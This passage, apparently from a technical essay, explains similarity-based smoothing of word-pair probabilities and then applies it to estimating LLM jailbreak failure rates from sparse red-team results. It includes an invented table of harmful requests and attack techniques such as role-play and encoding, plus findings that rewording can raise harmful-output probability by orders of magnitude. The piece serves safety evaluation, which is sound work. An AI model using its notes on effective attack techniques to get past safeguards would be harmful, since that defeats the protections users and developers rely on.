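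The formula doesn't show whether the neighbours are close enough to be useful. Adding 1.5 to all three divergences in the table shrinks every weight by the same factor, which cancels, so the estimate is still 0.017. Yet at a divergence of 1.6, the words that follow $w_1$ are typically about 40 times less likely after the neighbour. Only the threshold *t* excludes distant neighbours, and the value that worked best, 2.5, would keep all three. A larger γ for words with poor neighbours would help. Dagan and colleagues considered letting γ vary from word to word, but decided against it because it would have complicated training.

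The model also doesn't account for how much evidence supports a zero count. If $w_1$ occurred 10,000 times and $w_2$ never followed it, the rule of three puts the probability below about 3 in 10,000, if the occurrences are roughly independent. The formula's estimate can exceed that limit. Dagan and colleagues suggested adding such a limit in later work.

Lee's doctoral thesis, *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, gives a statistical reason for the exponential weight. If the *n* recorded uses of $w_1$ were random draws from the distribution of $w_1'$, the chance that they would show the frequencies observed for $w_1$ would be about $10^{-nD(w_1 \| w_1')}$. The weight has the same form, with β in place of *n*. But for a word seen 1,000 times, using the real *n* would give a neighbour with a divergence of 0.1 a weight $10^{100}$ times that of a neighbour with a divergence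 of 0.2, so the average would depend almost entirely on the closest word. A β of 4 weights neighbours as if the word appeared only four times in the corpus. That value comes from trial and error, not from the sampling argument.

### Four measures of similarity

All the measures compare what the two words occur with. Write $p(w_2)$ for $P(w_2 \mid w_1)$ and $p'(w_2)$ for $P(w_2 \mid w_1')$.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the *D* in the weight above, is

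$$D(w_1 \| w_1') = \sum_{w_2} p(w_2) \log \frac{p(w_2)}{p'(w_2)}.$$

The divergence is the average log of the ratio between the two probabilities, taken over the words that follow $w_1$. With logarithms to base 10, a divergence of 1 means that those words are typically ten times as likely after $w_1$ as after $w_1'$. The divergence becomes infinite if $p'$ is zero for any word that follows $w_1$, which happens very often with raw counts. Dagan and colleagues therefore replaced the zeros with Katz's estimates before comparing words. They also used Katz's estimates when averaging the neighbours' probabilities, so a neighbour that never preceded $w_2$ contributes a fallback estimate.

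The KL divergence depends on the order of the two words. The 1994 paper presents this as an advantage. Dagan and colleagues argued that their choice of order would give more influence to words with sharp distributions, concentrated on a few contexts, which ought to be more informative about other words than flat ones are. Their order does not always do this. If a flat word has probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 for two contexts, and a sharp word has 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.22 from flat to sharp and 0.16 from sharp to flat. The sharp word therefore gets less weight in estimating the flat word than the flat word gets in estimating the sharp one.

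The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m = (p+p')/2$:

$$J(w_1,w_1') = \tfrac12 D(p \| m) + \tfrac12 D(p' \| m).$$

Since *m* is positive wherever either distribution is, *J* can be computed from raw counts. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, about 0.30 in base 10, for words with no contexts in common. The weight is again $10^{-\beta J}$.

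The *L*₁ distance adds up the absolute differences:

$$L(w_1,w_1') = \sum_{w_2} \bigl|p(w_2) - p'(w_2)\bigr|.$$

The $L_1$ distance $L$ between two words' distributions runs from 0 to 2, reaching 2 when the distributions don't overlap. The weight is $(2-L)^\beta$. Half the distance is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

Dagan and colleagues took the confusion probability from Essen and Steinbiss, who had used it in 1992 to smooth a language model. It can be written as

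$$P_C(w_1' \mid w_1) = \sum_{w_2} P(w_2 \mid w_1)\,P(w_1' \mid w_2).$$

Suppose we randomly pick a word that occurs with $w_1$, then randomly pick a word that occurs with that one. $P_C$ is the chance that the second pick is $w_1'$. It serves directly as the weight, with no β to tune.

On the invented corpus, Katz's model made "eat tea" four times as likely as "eat peaches". The *L*₁ distance from "eat" is 1.0 for "buy", 1.8 for "drink" and 2.0 for "sell". With β = 4 the weights are 1, 0.0016 and 0, so the estimates come almost entirely from "buy". If γ is zero, "eat peaches" gets 0.083 of the reserved probability of 0.167, and "eat tea" gets 0.0004. These estimates are much better than Katz's, but "eat milk" also gets 0.083, because "buy milk" occurs in the corpus.

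The KL divergence does worse here. Computed from Katz's estimates, it is 0.18 for "sell", 0.25 for "buy" and 0.52 for "drink". "Sell" is nearest even though it shares no noun with "eat", because two thirds of its probability comes from the fallback estimate, which favours common nouns such as "bread". With the same β, "eat tea" would still be twice as likely as "eat peaches". A 20-pair corpus exaggerates the problem, but any word with few observations will look similar to others partly because of how the model estimated its unseen pairs.

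The measures disagree on real data too. Dagan and colleagues listed the nouns closest to "guy", judging each noun by the verbs that take it as their object in a year of news reports:

| Measure | Closest words to "guy", nearest first |
|---|---|
| *L*₁ distance | kid, lot, thing, man, doctor, girl, rest, son, bit |
| Jensen–Shannon | kid, thing, lot, man, mother, doctor, friend, boy, son |
| Confusion probability | role, people, fire, *guy*, man, year, lot, today, way, part |

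By the confusion probability, "role" is the word most similar to "guy", "guy" itself is only fourth, and "kid" is 80th. The two-step choice produces this ranking because "play" is one of the more common verbs with "guy", and "role" is a likely noun to choose after "play". Frequent nouns also have an advantage because more paths lead to them. By *L*₁ distance, "role" is 173rd. "Guy" and "kid" share four of their ten most likely verbs ("see", "get", "tell" and "give"), while "guy" and "role" share only "play".

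Even the best neighbour is not very close. The *L*₁ distance between "guy" and "kid" is 1.23, so turning one distribution into the other would mean moving 61% of the probability. Some of that gap is probably noise from small counts.

All four measures compute similarity from the same table of counts that the model is meant to complete. Ordinary nearest-neighbour methods compare objects by features separate from what is being predicted, such as a patient's age and blood pressure when predicting a disease. Dagan and colleagues had no such features, because they knew only which words each word occurred with. Similarity of meaning can also be a poor substitute, as Lee points out in *Measures of Distributional Similarity*. "Chance" and "probability" are synonyms, but one may be a bad guide to which words occur with the other. Using the counts makes the measure relevant to the prediction, because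 words count as similar exactly when their counts so far lead to similar predictions. However, the neighbours of a word with few counts are unreliable, and no neighbours can be found for a word with none.

### Newspaper text and speech recognition

The 1994 experiment used 40.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* from 1987 to 1989 and a vocabulary of 20,000 words. The baseline was a back-off model from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that followed Katz's design. To save space, it treated pairs seen only once as unseen. Dagan and colleagues chose the four parameters on a separate sample of 57,500 words and tested the model on another 18,000, in which 10.6% of word pairs were unseen.

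The best settings were *k* = 60, *t* = 2.5, β = 4 and γ = 0.15. With these, perplexity was just over 20% lower than the baseline on unseen pairs and 2.4% lower over the whole test, where it fell from 237.4 to 231.7. These figures are consistent because perplexity is a geometric average. If it is multiplied by 0.795 on 10.6% of the pairs and stays the same on the rest, overall perplexity is multiplied by $0.795^{0.106}$, or 0.976.

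A 20% cut means that the unseen pairs that did turn up got about 26% more probability, on a geometric average, than Katz's method gave them. This gain is real but small compared with the possible error for a single pair, such as "eat tea".

Most of the benefit came from a few neighbours. The reduction was 16.9% with *k* = 10 and 19.8% with *k* = 30, and it hardly changed beyond *k* = 60. The best γ was 0.3 for 10 neighbours and 0.1 for 70 or more. Dagan and colleagues concluded that the overall frequency of $w_2$ can mostly replace the neighbours beyond the nearest 30 or so.

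Dagan and colleagues also tried the model in a speech recogniser. For each of 403 test sentences, the recogniser had produced a network of candidate word sequences, with scores for sound and for language. They replaced the language scores with their model's and compared the winning sentences with the baseline's. Of the 96 words where the two versions disagreed and one was right, the similarity model got 64 right and the baseline 32. A split that uneven is unlikely to be chance, but these cases were few compared with all the recogniser's mistakes, so the overall word error rate fell only from 21.4% to 20.9%.

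In one sentence, the baseline produced "he whispers to made a", which the new model corrected to "he whispers to an aide". In another, the baseline correctly transcribed "in the darkness past the church", but the new model changed "past" to "passed". The new model also tended to insert small words such as "of" where written text would have a comma.

Unseen triples are much more common than unseen pairs. In the same newspaper, only 58.6% of the triples in a test sample had occurred in 40 million words of training text. If similarity smoothing improved the other 41.4% as much as it improved unseen pairs, overall perplexity would fall by about 9%. Smoothing triples would require finding neighbours for word pairs, which are far more numerous than single words and each occur less often. Dagan and colleagues did not test smoothing on triples, but they suggested calculating the similarity of two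 pairs from the similarities of their words.

### Choosing between two verbs

In the 1997 experiment, Dagan and colleagues extracted verbs and their objects from 44 million words of 1988 Associated Press news, keeping the 1,000 most frequent nouns. They used 80% of the pairs (587,833) to build the models. From the rest, they removed every pair that had occurred in the first 80%, which left 17,152 unseen pairs for tuning and testing.

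Each test item combined the real verb with another of nearly the same frequency to make a "pseudo-word". For instance, "take action" became "{make, take} action", and the model had to pick the original verb. The correct verb is known from the data, so nobody has to label the items. A tie counted as half an error.

Raw relative frequencies gave zero for both verbs every time, so their error rate was exactly 0.50. Katz's model had error rates between 0.51 and 0.52 on the five test sets. It was bound to do poorly because Dagan and colleagues had matched the overall frequencies that it relies on. The comparison shows how much information there is beyond frequency, but it is little guide to how Katz's model would do in ordinary use.

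All the similarity methods did almost 40% better than back-off. As a cut in the error rate, that means going from 0.51 to a little over 0.3. They were also much better than a version that averaged over all 1,000 nouns with random weights, so the gain came from similarity and not just from averaging. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was best on every test set. Its average lead over the confusion probability was only 0.0082, which could well be chance. (The KL divergence needs smoothed data and the confusion probability can't use it, so Dagan and colleagues left the KL divergence out of the main comparison.)

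Katz found that a back-off model performs just as well when it ignores word pairs seen only once. Dagan and colleagues tested whether this held in their experiment by deleting all 82,407 such pairs, 14% of the training data. The back-off model's error rate stayed the same to three decimal places, but every similarity method got worse. After the deletion, the error rate with the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.024 lower than with the confusion probability, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

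The likely reason is that these measures depend on the verbs two nouns share, and most verbs are rare. In the full data, 65% of the verbs occurred with ten or fewer nouns, so deleting pairs that occur only once removes many of the overlaps. After the deletion, "kid", "lot" and "thing" remained the closest words to "guy" by *L*₁ distance, but "man", "doctor" and "girl" were replaced by "reason", "break" and "ball". A single observation can help find neighbours even if it hardly matters for estimating its own pair. The *Wall Street Journal* model did not use such pairs, and might have done better with them.

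Dagan and colleagues also tried a simple majority vote, in which each of the *k* nearest nouns counted as one vote for a verb, so the choice of weights had no effect. Neighbours chosen by the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the *L*₁ distance still gave better answers than those chosen by the confusion probability, especially when *k* was small.

Lee later used the same vote and data to compare seven measures. The best three were *L*₁, Jensen–Shannon and Jaccard's coefficient, which is the number of verbs two nouns share divided by the number that occur with either. Jaccard's coefficient did well despite ignoring how often each verb occurs, so most of the useful information seems to be in which verbs the nouns share. Lee then designed an eighth measure, the skew divergence, which lowered the error rate by 4% compared with Jensen–Shannon. It is a lightly smoothed KL divergence from the neighbour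 to the target, the reverse of the direction in the 1994 model.

### Rankings and probabilities

The verb test checks only which of two pairs is more likely, so a low error rate is no evidence that a particular estimate is accurate. If the true probabilities are 0.02 and 0.001, a model that estimates 0.0002 and 0.00001 passes, though both estimates are a hundred times too low. Dagan and colleagues did not scale the weights to add up to one in this experiment, because a constant factor can't change the ranking.

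Perplexity depends on the size of the estimates, but the *Wall Street Journal* figure compares one model with another using an average over roughly 1,900 unseen pairs. That average can improve while many individual estimates remain far from the truth.

The ranking score depends heavily on the choice of the wrong answer. *Improving the Use of Pseudo-Words for Evaluating Selectional Preferences* (Chambers and Jurafsky, 2010) tested a later similarity model on 6,767 verb-noun pairs from the *New York Times*, this time asking for the right noun. The model was right 93.9% of the time when the alternative noun was drawn at random, but only 68.1% of the time when the alternative was the noun closest in frequency to the right one. Dagan and colleagues had matched frequencies closely, so their test was of the harder kind.

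Chambers and Jurafsky also included pairs that had occurred in training, which made up most of the text. With the closely matched nouns, choosing by relative frequency, with a coin toss for ties, was right 79.5% of the time, much more often than the similarity model. Using relative frequencies wherever they gave an answer and similarity elsewhere raised this to 80.8%. With about ten times as much text, the similarity model's accuracy fell from 66.8% to 65.5%, while that of relative frequencies rose from 78.4% to 81.2%. These results support the original design, which uses neighbours only for unseen pairs.

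Unlike Good–Turing estimation, averaging over neighbours does not rest on a mathematical identity. Two words can agree on every context seen so far and still differ on the next one, and no theorem in these papers limits how often that happens or how large the error can be. Dagan and colleagues acknowledged that "the justification for our similarity-based models is heuristic and empirical at present". The empirical justification comes from tests on English word pairs, where thousands of held-out examples could show whether similar words behaved alike.

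## Applying similarity smoothing to prompts and harmful outputs

A red team's results can be arranged like a table of word pairs. In the invented example below, each row is a harmful request and each column is an attack technique. Each cell gives the number of failures and the number of sampled outputs, and a dash marks an untested combination.

| | No technique | Role-play | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
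| Forge a passport | 0/100 | – | 1/100 |
| Forge a driving licence | 0/100 | 2/100 | – |
| Forge a prescription | 1/100 | 0/100 | 0/100 |
| Forge a banknote | – | 0/100 | 0/100 |
| Pick a lock | 9/100 | 18/100 | – |
| Total | 10/400 | 20/400 | 1/300 |

Real tables are much sparser. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes 11,100 human-labelled responses covering 100 harmful requests, 12 attack methods and 11 model set-ups. That is fewer than one response for each of the 13,200 possible combinations.

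Suppose that each cell stands for one fixed prompt, with failure probability $f(r,t)$ for request *r* and technique *t*. (If the team words the prompt differently each time, the cell's result estimates an average over those wordings.) The team wants to estimate *f* for the passport request with role-play. Following the model that Dagan and colleagues built for words, it can keep the technique fixed and average over similar requests:

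$$\hat f_{\text{SIM}}(r,t) = \frac{\sum_{r' \in S(r)} W(r,r')\,\dfrac{k(r',t)}{n(r',t)}}{\sum_{r' \in S(r)} W(r,r')}.$$

Here *k* is the number of failures in *n* trials, $S(r)$ is the set of neighbours that the team tested with technique *t*, and *W* is the weight of each neighbour. Statisticians call this kind of estimate kernel regression.

Say that a similarity measure gives weights of 0.6 to the driving licence, 0.3 to the prescription and 0.1 to the banknote, and excludes lock-picking as too distant. The estimate is

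$$0.6 \times \frac{2}{100} + 0.3 \times \frac{0}{100} + 0.1 \times \frac{0}{100} = 0.012,$$

or 1.2%. All of it comes from two harmful outputs about driving licences. A 95% interval for two failures in 100 trials runs from about 0.2% to 7.0%, so that neighbour's contribution alone could be anywhere from 0.15% to 4.2%.

If the driving-licence prompt had also passed all its tests, the estimate would be zero whatever the weights, because any weighted average of zeros is zero. But 300 clean tests don't show that the rate is zero. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, they are compatible with a weighted average as high as 1.8%, which would be the true value if the driving-licence prompt failed 3% of the time and the other two never did. That limit is for the average of the three neighbours, and it applies to the passport prompt only if that prompt behaves as they do.

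This construction is an analogy. None of the published estimators discussed below applies the word-pair model to harmful outputs, although some use related averages. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) comes closest in form. It predicts missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. One of the methods it compares averages a model's scores on the benchmarks most correlated with the missing one, weighted by correlation. That method predicts overall benchmark scores, not the chance that a particular prompt produces harm.

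### How often a prompt occurs and how often it fails

Both Katz and Dagan's group estimated how often word pairs occur. A model's failure rate depends on the probability $P(r,t)$ that each combination occurs in use and the probability $f(r,t)$ that the model fails when it does.

A zero in a table of word-pair counts is evidence that the pair is rare, because the pair could have appeared in the corpus, but an empty cell in a test table provides no such evidence about *f*, because nobody tried that combination.

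A common technique is not necessarily the most effective. In the human red-teaming data of *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51.0% of the dialogues, but poisoning attacks had the highest success rate of any family, at 17.2%.

Estimating *f* doesn't require Katz's normaliser, which makes the probabilities of the next word sum to one. Failure probabilities have no required sum. With role-play, a model might fail on every request or on none. If the team scaled its estimates for the five requests in the table to sum to one, they would average 20% for any model. The discounts are also unnecessary, since they exist only to free probability for unseen pairs.

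The normaliser also limited the errors in the estimates. In the invented corpus of verbs and nouns, the unseen pairs shared a fixed 30% of the probability, so overestimating one meant underestimating another. The prompt table has no such fixed total, so the estimates for its empty cells could all be too low.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, keep the two quantities separate. They estimate a success probability for each kind of task, then combine these probabilities, weighting each by that task's share of use. In software engineering, this set of shares is called an operational profile. If the pattern of use changes, the team can change the weights without repeating the tests.

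The choice of weights can greatly change a model's overall accuracy. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) analyses tests in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling the questions gives an overall accuracy of about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. Weighting the two domains equally, as the paper's model does, gives about 66%. Users would see one of these accuracies only if their own mix of coding and reasoning questions matched the weights behind it.

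### When technique and request interact

Katz's model falls back on the overall frequency of the second word. The equivalent here is the technique's average failure rate, which is 20/400, or 5%, for role-play. That is about four times the estimate from the neighbours, and 18 of the 20 failures come from lock-picking. Using this average for the passport request assumes that role-play works equally well on every request.

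A better fallback also takes account of how the request fared with other techniques. A common way to do this uses the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{f(r,t)}{1-f(r,t)} = a + b_r + c_t.$$

The term $b_r$ depends only on the request and $c_t$ only on the technique, so a technique multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor for every request. If the true factor varies between requests, technique and request interact, and the equation needs another term $d_{rt}$ for each combination. An untested combination has no data of its own from which to estimate $d_{rt}$.

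Maple and colleagues provide evidence of interaction. They tested the same requests with and without attacks, and published the rates for each kind of hazard, averaged over eleven attacks and eight models. The last column below is calculated from those rates:

| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 12.6 |
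| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 5.7 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 1.3 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | 0.8 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 1.8 |

If attacks had multiplied the odds by 1.8 for every hazard, the rate for violent crimes would have risen to about 2.8%, but it rose to nearly six times that. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have more refusal behaviour to get around for some requests because models refuse those requests very reliably when someone states them plainly.

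False flags may explain part of the pattern. The judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in a human-labelled set. Its false-positive rate in the benchmark must have been lower, because it flagged only 18.65% of all the responses under attack. But if it often mistook the odd style of attacked responses for harm, that would push the rates for all hazards closer together. The published figures also don't give a rate for each combination of attack and hazard, so they can't show which techniques interact with which hazards.

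*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested three versions of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt based on the target's replies, on 100 requests. Different versions succeeded on different requests. An average success rate doesn't show this, because two versions that each succeed on 30 requests might succeed on the same 30 or on as many as 60 between them. The paper recommends reporting the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) includes interaction terms in its regression that let the effect of the prompt's language vary by technique and by kind of harm.

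Similarity smoothing can capture interactions that neighbouring requests share. If role-play is unusually effective for forgery, it will have produced failures for driving licences and prescriptions, and the average will include them. But the method misses an interaction confined to one request, as would happen if the developer had trained the model to refuse role-play about every forged document except passports.

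Matrix completion uses interactions shared across the whole table. It fits a few hidden numbers for every row and column, so that multiplying a row's numbers by the corresponding numbers for a column and adding the products reproduces the observed cells. The same calculation then fills the empty cells. A table of 100 requests and 12 techniques has 1,200 cells, but with two hidden numbers per row and column, the method estimates only 224 numbers. It works well if a few underlying patterns explain most of the results.

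Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, complete a table of models and prompts to save on testing new models. They warn against simply averaging the completed table, because predictions that run too low make the average too low as well. Their correction, in a simplified form, is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1N \sum_{\text{all } j} \hat y_j + \frac1n \sum_{\text{tested } j} (y_j - \hat y_j),$$

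where $\hat y_j$ is the prediction for prompt *j*, made without using that prompt's own result, and $y_j$ is the result. Suppose the predictions average 2.0% over 10,000 prompts. On the 500 prompts that the team tested, they average 1.8%, but the model failed 3.0% of the time. The corrected estimate is 2.0 + (3.0 − 1.8), or 3.2%. The corrected average remains valid even if the predictions are poor, and in tests the method narrowed confidence intervals by up to 30%.

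The correction works for the average because the tested prompts show how far off the predictions are overall. It can't correct the prediction for an individual empty cell because there is no result to compare that prediction with.

### Similar wording and similar failures

Dagan and colleagues could measure the similarity between words only from co-occurrence counts. The equivalent for a red team is to compare the failure profiles of two requests, meaning how each fared with the same techniques or against the same models. A red team can also compare the text of its prompts, usually with embeddings. These are lists of numbers that a language model produces from texts, and they tend to be close for texts with similar meanings.

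An embedding can be computed for any prompt, even an untested one, but a model may treat two similarly worded requests quite differently. Failure profiles measure the behaviour that matters, but they require test results, and when failures are rare, most profiles contain only zeros. A prompt with a 1% failure probability has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests. In the invented table, the passport and driving-licence requests share only one tested column, and both show 0/100 there. Results from other models, which may fail more often, can make the profiles more informative.

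Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, compared embeddings with profiles built from other models' results. Their estimator is a Gaussian process, which combines a prior guess for each prompt with the results for related prompts. With a single tested neighbour $x'$, the estimate for prompt *x* is

$$\hat f(x) = m(x) + \frac{c(x,x')}{c(x',x')+\sigma^2}\,\bigl(y' - m(x')\bigr).$$

Here *m* is the prior guess, $y'$ is the neighbour's result, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in that result, and $c(x,x')$ is the covariance, which measures how strongly the two prompts' failure probabilities are expected to vary together. If the neighbour fails more than expected, the estimate for *x* rises by a fraction of the excess. For an unrelated neighbour that fraction is zero, so the estimate and its uncertainty stay at their prior values. The word-pair average, by contrast, counts distant neighbours in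 full when there are no closer ones.

*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses prompt embeddings to predict how likely a model in training is to succeed on each prompt. A plain Gaussian process can produce probability estimates below 0 or above 1, so the paper passes the estimate through an S-shaped function whose output is always between 0 and 1.

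Huang and colleagues tested 1% of the prompts in each of nine test sets and estimated the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the whole set. These are the errors, in percentage points, for the four sets concerned with safety:

| Test set | Failure profiles | Text embeddings | Random sample, no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 6.7 | 17.8 | 10.0 |
| DIVE | 0.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Jigsaw | 1.6 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
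| ToxicChat | 0.2 | 12.5 | 6.4 |

Profiles had the smallest error of the three on all nine sets. Embeddings did worse than a simple random sample on seven of them. Tuning the embeddings on past results reduced their error on seven sets, but profiles still did better on all nine.

These results favour failure profiles, with some reservations. The profiles require other models' results on exactly the same prompts, which a newly written prompt won't have. Including dissimilar models could increase the error up to a hundredfold. The errors are for the average over a whole test set, where overestimates and underestimates for individual prompts cancel out. On the four safety sets, the model was rating content, and a "failure" meant that its rating disagreed with human labels, not that it wrote something harmful, which is probably much rarer.

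### Pooling sparse cells

The weighted average does not account for how many trials each neighbour's failure rate is based on. A neighbour with one failure in one trial would enter the average as 100%, just like a neighbour with 100 failures in 100 trials. Hierarchical models avoid this by pulling failure rates based on few trials towards a shared mean.

The simplest is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that the failure probabilities of a group of cells come from one beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Let *m* be the mean of that distribution and ν its strength, which acts like a number of imaginary earlier trials. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the estimate for a cell is

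$$\hat f = \frac{\nu m + k}{\nu + n}.$$

This is an average of *m* and the cell's own rate, with weight $n/(n+\nu)$ on the latter. With *m* = 1% and ν = 50:

| Result | Raw rate | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 100% | 2.9% | 0.2% to 9.0% |
| 2/100 | 2% | 1.7% | 0.3% to 4.2% |
| 0/100 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.0% to 1.7% |
| Not tested | – | 1.0% | 0.0% to 5.0% |

With smoothing, the single failure no longer dominates, the cell tested without failures gets an estimate above zero, and the untested cell has a wide interval. By contrast, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt its own independent beta distribution. Testing one prompt therefore doesn't change the estimate for another, so an untested prompt keeps its initial estimate.

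Other models pool in much the same way. Luettgau and colleagues pool on the log-odds scale, and recommend this for tests with fewer than about 20 results each. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) pools results for groups of people defined by more than one attribute. It multiplies each group's difference from the mean by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\tau^2$ is the real variation between groups and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in that group's result.

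The team can estimate *m* and ν from the table. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, choose the values that make all the observed counts together most probable. Writing $\alpha = \nu m$ and $\beta = \nu(1-m)$, they maximise

$$\sum_i \bigl[\ln B(k_i+\alpha,\; n_i-k_i+\beta) - \ln B(\alpha,\beta)\bigr],$$

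where *B* is the beta function and *i* runs over the requests. In a simulation with 159 requests and an average failure probability of 9%, 50 samples per request gave almost as good a fit as 1,000.

Rare failures are harder to estimate because, if every count is zero, the most probable value of *m* is zero, and so is the pooled estimate. The team can avoid this by setting *m* and ν from prior judgement, but the estimate then depends heavily on that judgement. For a cell with no failures in 100 trials, letting *m* range from 0.1% to 2% and ν from 10 to 200 gives estimates from 0.009% to 1.3%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use ranges of priors for this reason and report the resulting range of estimates.

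Pooling also requires deciding which cells share a mean. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) sorts 2,622 attack prompts into 12 categories and merges categories with few prompts into larger ones, such as self-harm into hate speech. The merged category's average is a poor estimate for self-harm prompts if a model handles the two subjects differently.

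The team can replace the shared mean with an estimate from similar prompts. If it sets *m* to the neighbours' estimate of 1.2% and keeps ν at 50, the estimate for the passport prompt falls to 0.86% after 20 clean tests of that prompt and to 0.06% after 1,000, so the neighbours affect the estimate most when the prompt has few results of its own.

### The four premises

The case for using neighbours' results to estimate the failure rate on untested prompts rests on four premises:

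1. The similarity premise is that prompts the measure calls close have close failure probabilities. If each neighbour's probability is within ε of the target's, so is their true weighted average. The claim therefore can't be finer than ε, and to show that a prompt fails less than once in 10,000 times, ε has to be smaller than that. If the premise is false, the passport prompt could fail 40% of the time while its neighbours average 1.2%. Further tests of the neighbours would make the 1.2% more precise without bringing it any closer to 40%.

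2. The resolution premise is that the team tested the neighbours often enough to show a rate as small as the one claimed. Three neighbours that each fail once in 10,000 times would pass 100 tests apiece with probability 97%. The estimate would then be zero or, with pooling, would depend mostly on the prior. Perfectly chosen neighbours don't help with this.

3. The sampling premise is that the team selected its test prompts and recorded results in a known way that does not depend on the outcomes. Suppose it runs 100 trials on each of many prompts that fail 1% of the time, but records only those with at least one failure. The recorded rate will average 1.6%. If the team skips prompts that it expects to fail, the estimate can be too low instead. Fisch and colleagues assume that the choice of which cells to test is independent of the prompts. Film ratings break a similar assumption, because people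 choose what to watch. *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (2026) models the pattern of missing ratings together with the ratings themselves, and reduces the prediction error by more than 0.02 on a standard set of film ratings. But the ratings it held out for testing also came from films that people had chosen to rate, so the test can't show how well the method predicts ratings for films they avoided.

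4. The stability premise is that prompts met in use come from the distribution for which the team made the estimate. The failure probability of one fixed prompt doesn't depend on that distribution, but a failure rate does, and so does the result for a cell that stands for many wordings. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values belong to the chosen set of requests and may change with it. In the invented table, if people using role-play switched from driving licences to lock-picking, the observed failure rate would go from 2% to 18% with no change in the model.

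## Whether similar prompts fail at similar rates

To test the similarity premise, a team has to say how close is close enough. Mathematicians call a function Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs. For failure probabilities, the condition is

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,d(x,x'),$$

where *d* is the distance between two prompts, measured for example from their embeddings, and *L* is a constant. If the condition holds, the weighted average of the neighbours' true failure probabilities is off by at most *L* times their average distance from the target. With *L* = 0.1 and an average distance of 0.05, the error is at most 0.005.

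An error of half a percentage point matters little for a prompt that fails 10% of the time. But if the true failure probability is one in a million, an estimate of 0.5% is 5,000 times too high. The condition also becomes too easy to satisfy when failures are rare. If no prompt fails more than 0.1% of the time, any two failure probabilities are within 0.1 percentage points of each other, even if the prompts have nothing in common. Finding that similar prompts have failure probabilities this close is then no evidence that the similarity measure works.

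For rare failures, the useful condition is on the logarithm:

$$|\log_{10} f(x) - \log_{10} f(x')| \le L\,d(x,x').$$

Two prompts at distance *d* then have failure probabilities within a factor of $10^{Ld}$ of each other, and so does the average of several neighbours within that distance. With *L* = 10 and *d* = 0.1, the factor is 10. A true neighbour average of one in a million would then put the target between one in ten million and one in 100,000. (The logarithm requires *f* to be above zero. That is normally true when the model can draw any token, but not when it always takes the most likely one.)

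Some methods for predicting failure work on the first scale. *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs* (2025) trains a small network to predict a jailbreak's probability of success from the target model's hidden states, the numbers that model computes while processing the prompt. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction. Predicting 0.1% when the truth is one in a million adds about 0.000001 to that error, while predicting 50% when the truth is 60% adds 0.01. Rare failures therefore have almost no influence on what the network learns.

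### Rewording a request

If the logarithmic condition holds anywhere, it should hold for two wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues tested this by having another language model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, without attempting a jailbreak. They then estimated the failure probability of every version by sampling from a deliberately unsafe variant of the target model and reweighting the results. Rewording a request often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

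Phi-4, a small open model, had an estimated failure probability of $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ on a request for how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ on a rewrite that asked for ways to "belittle" someone. The absolute difference is only 0.0015, but the ratio is 300 million, or about 8.5 orders of magnitude. If an embedding placed the two prompts 0.1 apart, the logarithmic condition would hold only if *L* were at least 85. The failure rate of a neighbour at that distance could then differ from the prompt's own rate by a factor of 300 million in either direction, so it would be useless as an estimate.

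The most harmful wording also depended on the model. For this request, Phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each had a different worst rewrite.

The figure of 300 million exaggerates the usual effect of rewording, because the table it comes from shows only the worst of the 25 rewrites. Even with moderate variation, such as logarithms of the failure probabilities that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the worst rewrite would typically be about 90 times as likely to fail as the median one. The highest estimate also tends to be too high by chance.

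Direct sampling can't check the smallest values either. At a probability of $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$, seeing one failure would take about 200 billion samples on average. A run of 10,000 samples without a failure would show only that the original wording fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. That bound is a fifth of the rewrite's estimated rate. If the original's true rate were one in a million, the rewrite's estimated rate would be 1,500 times as high.

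The larger values are easier to check. Angell and colleagues took 100 requests and sampled 100 outputs for each original and for the rewrite with the highest estimate. These are the shares of requests that produced at least one harmful output:

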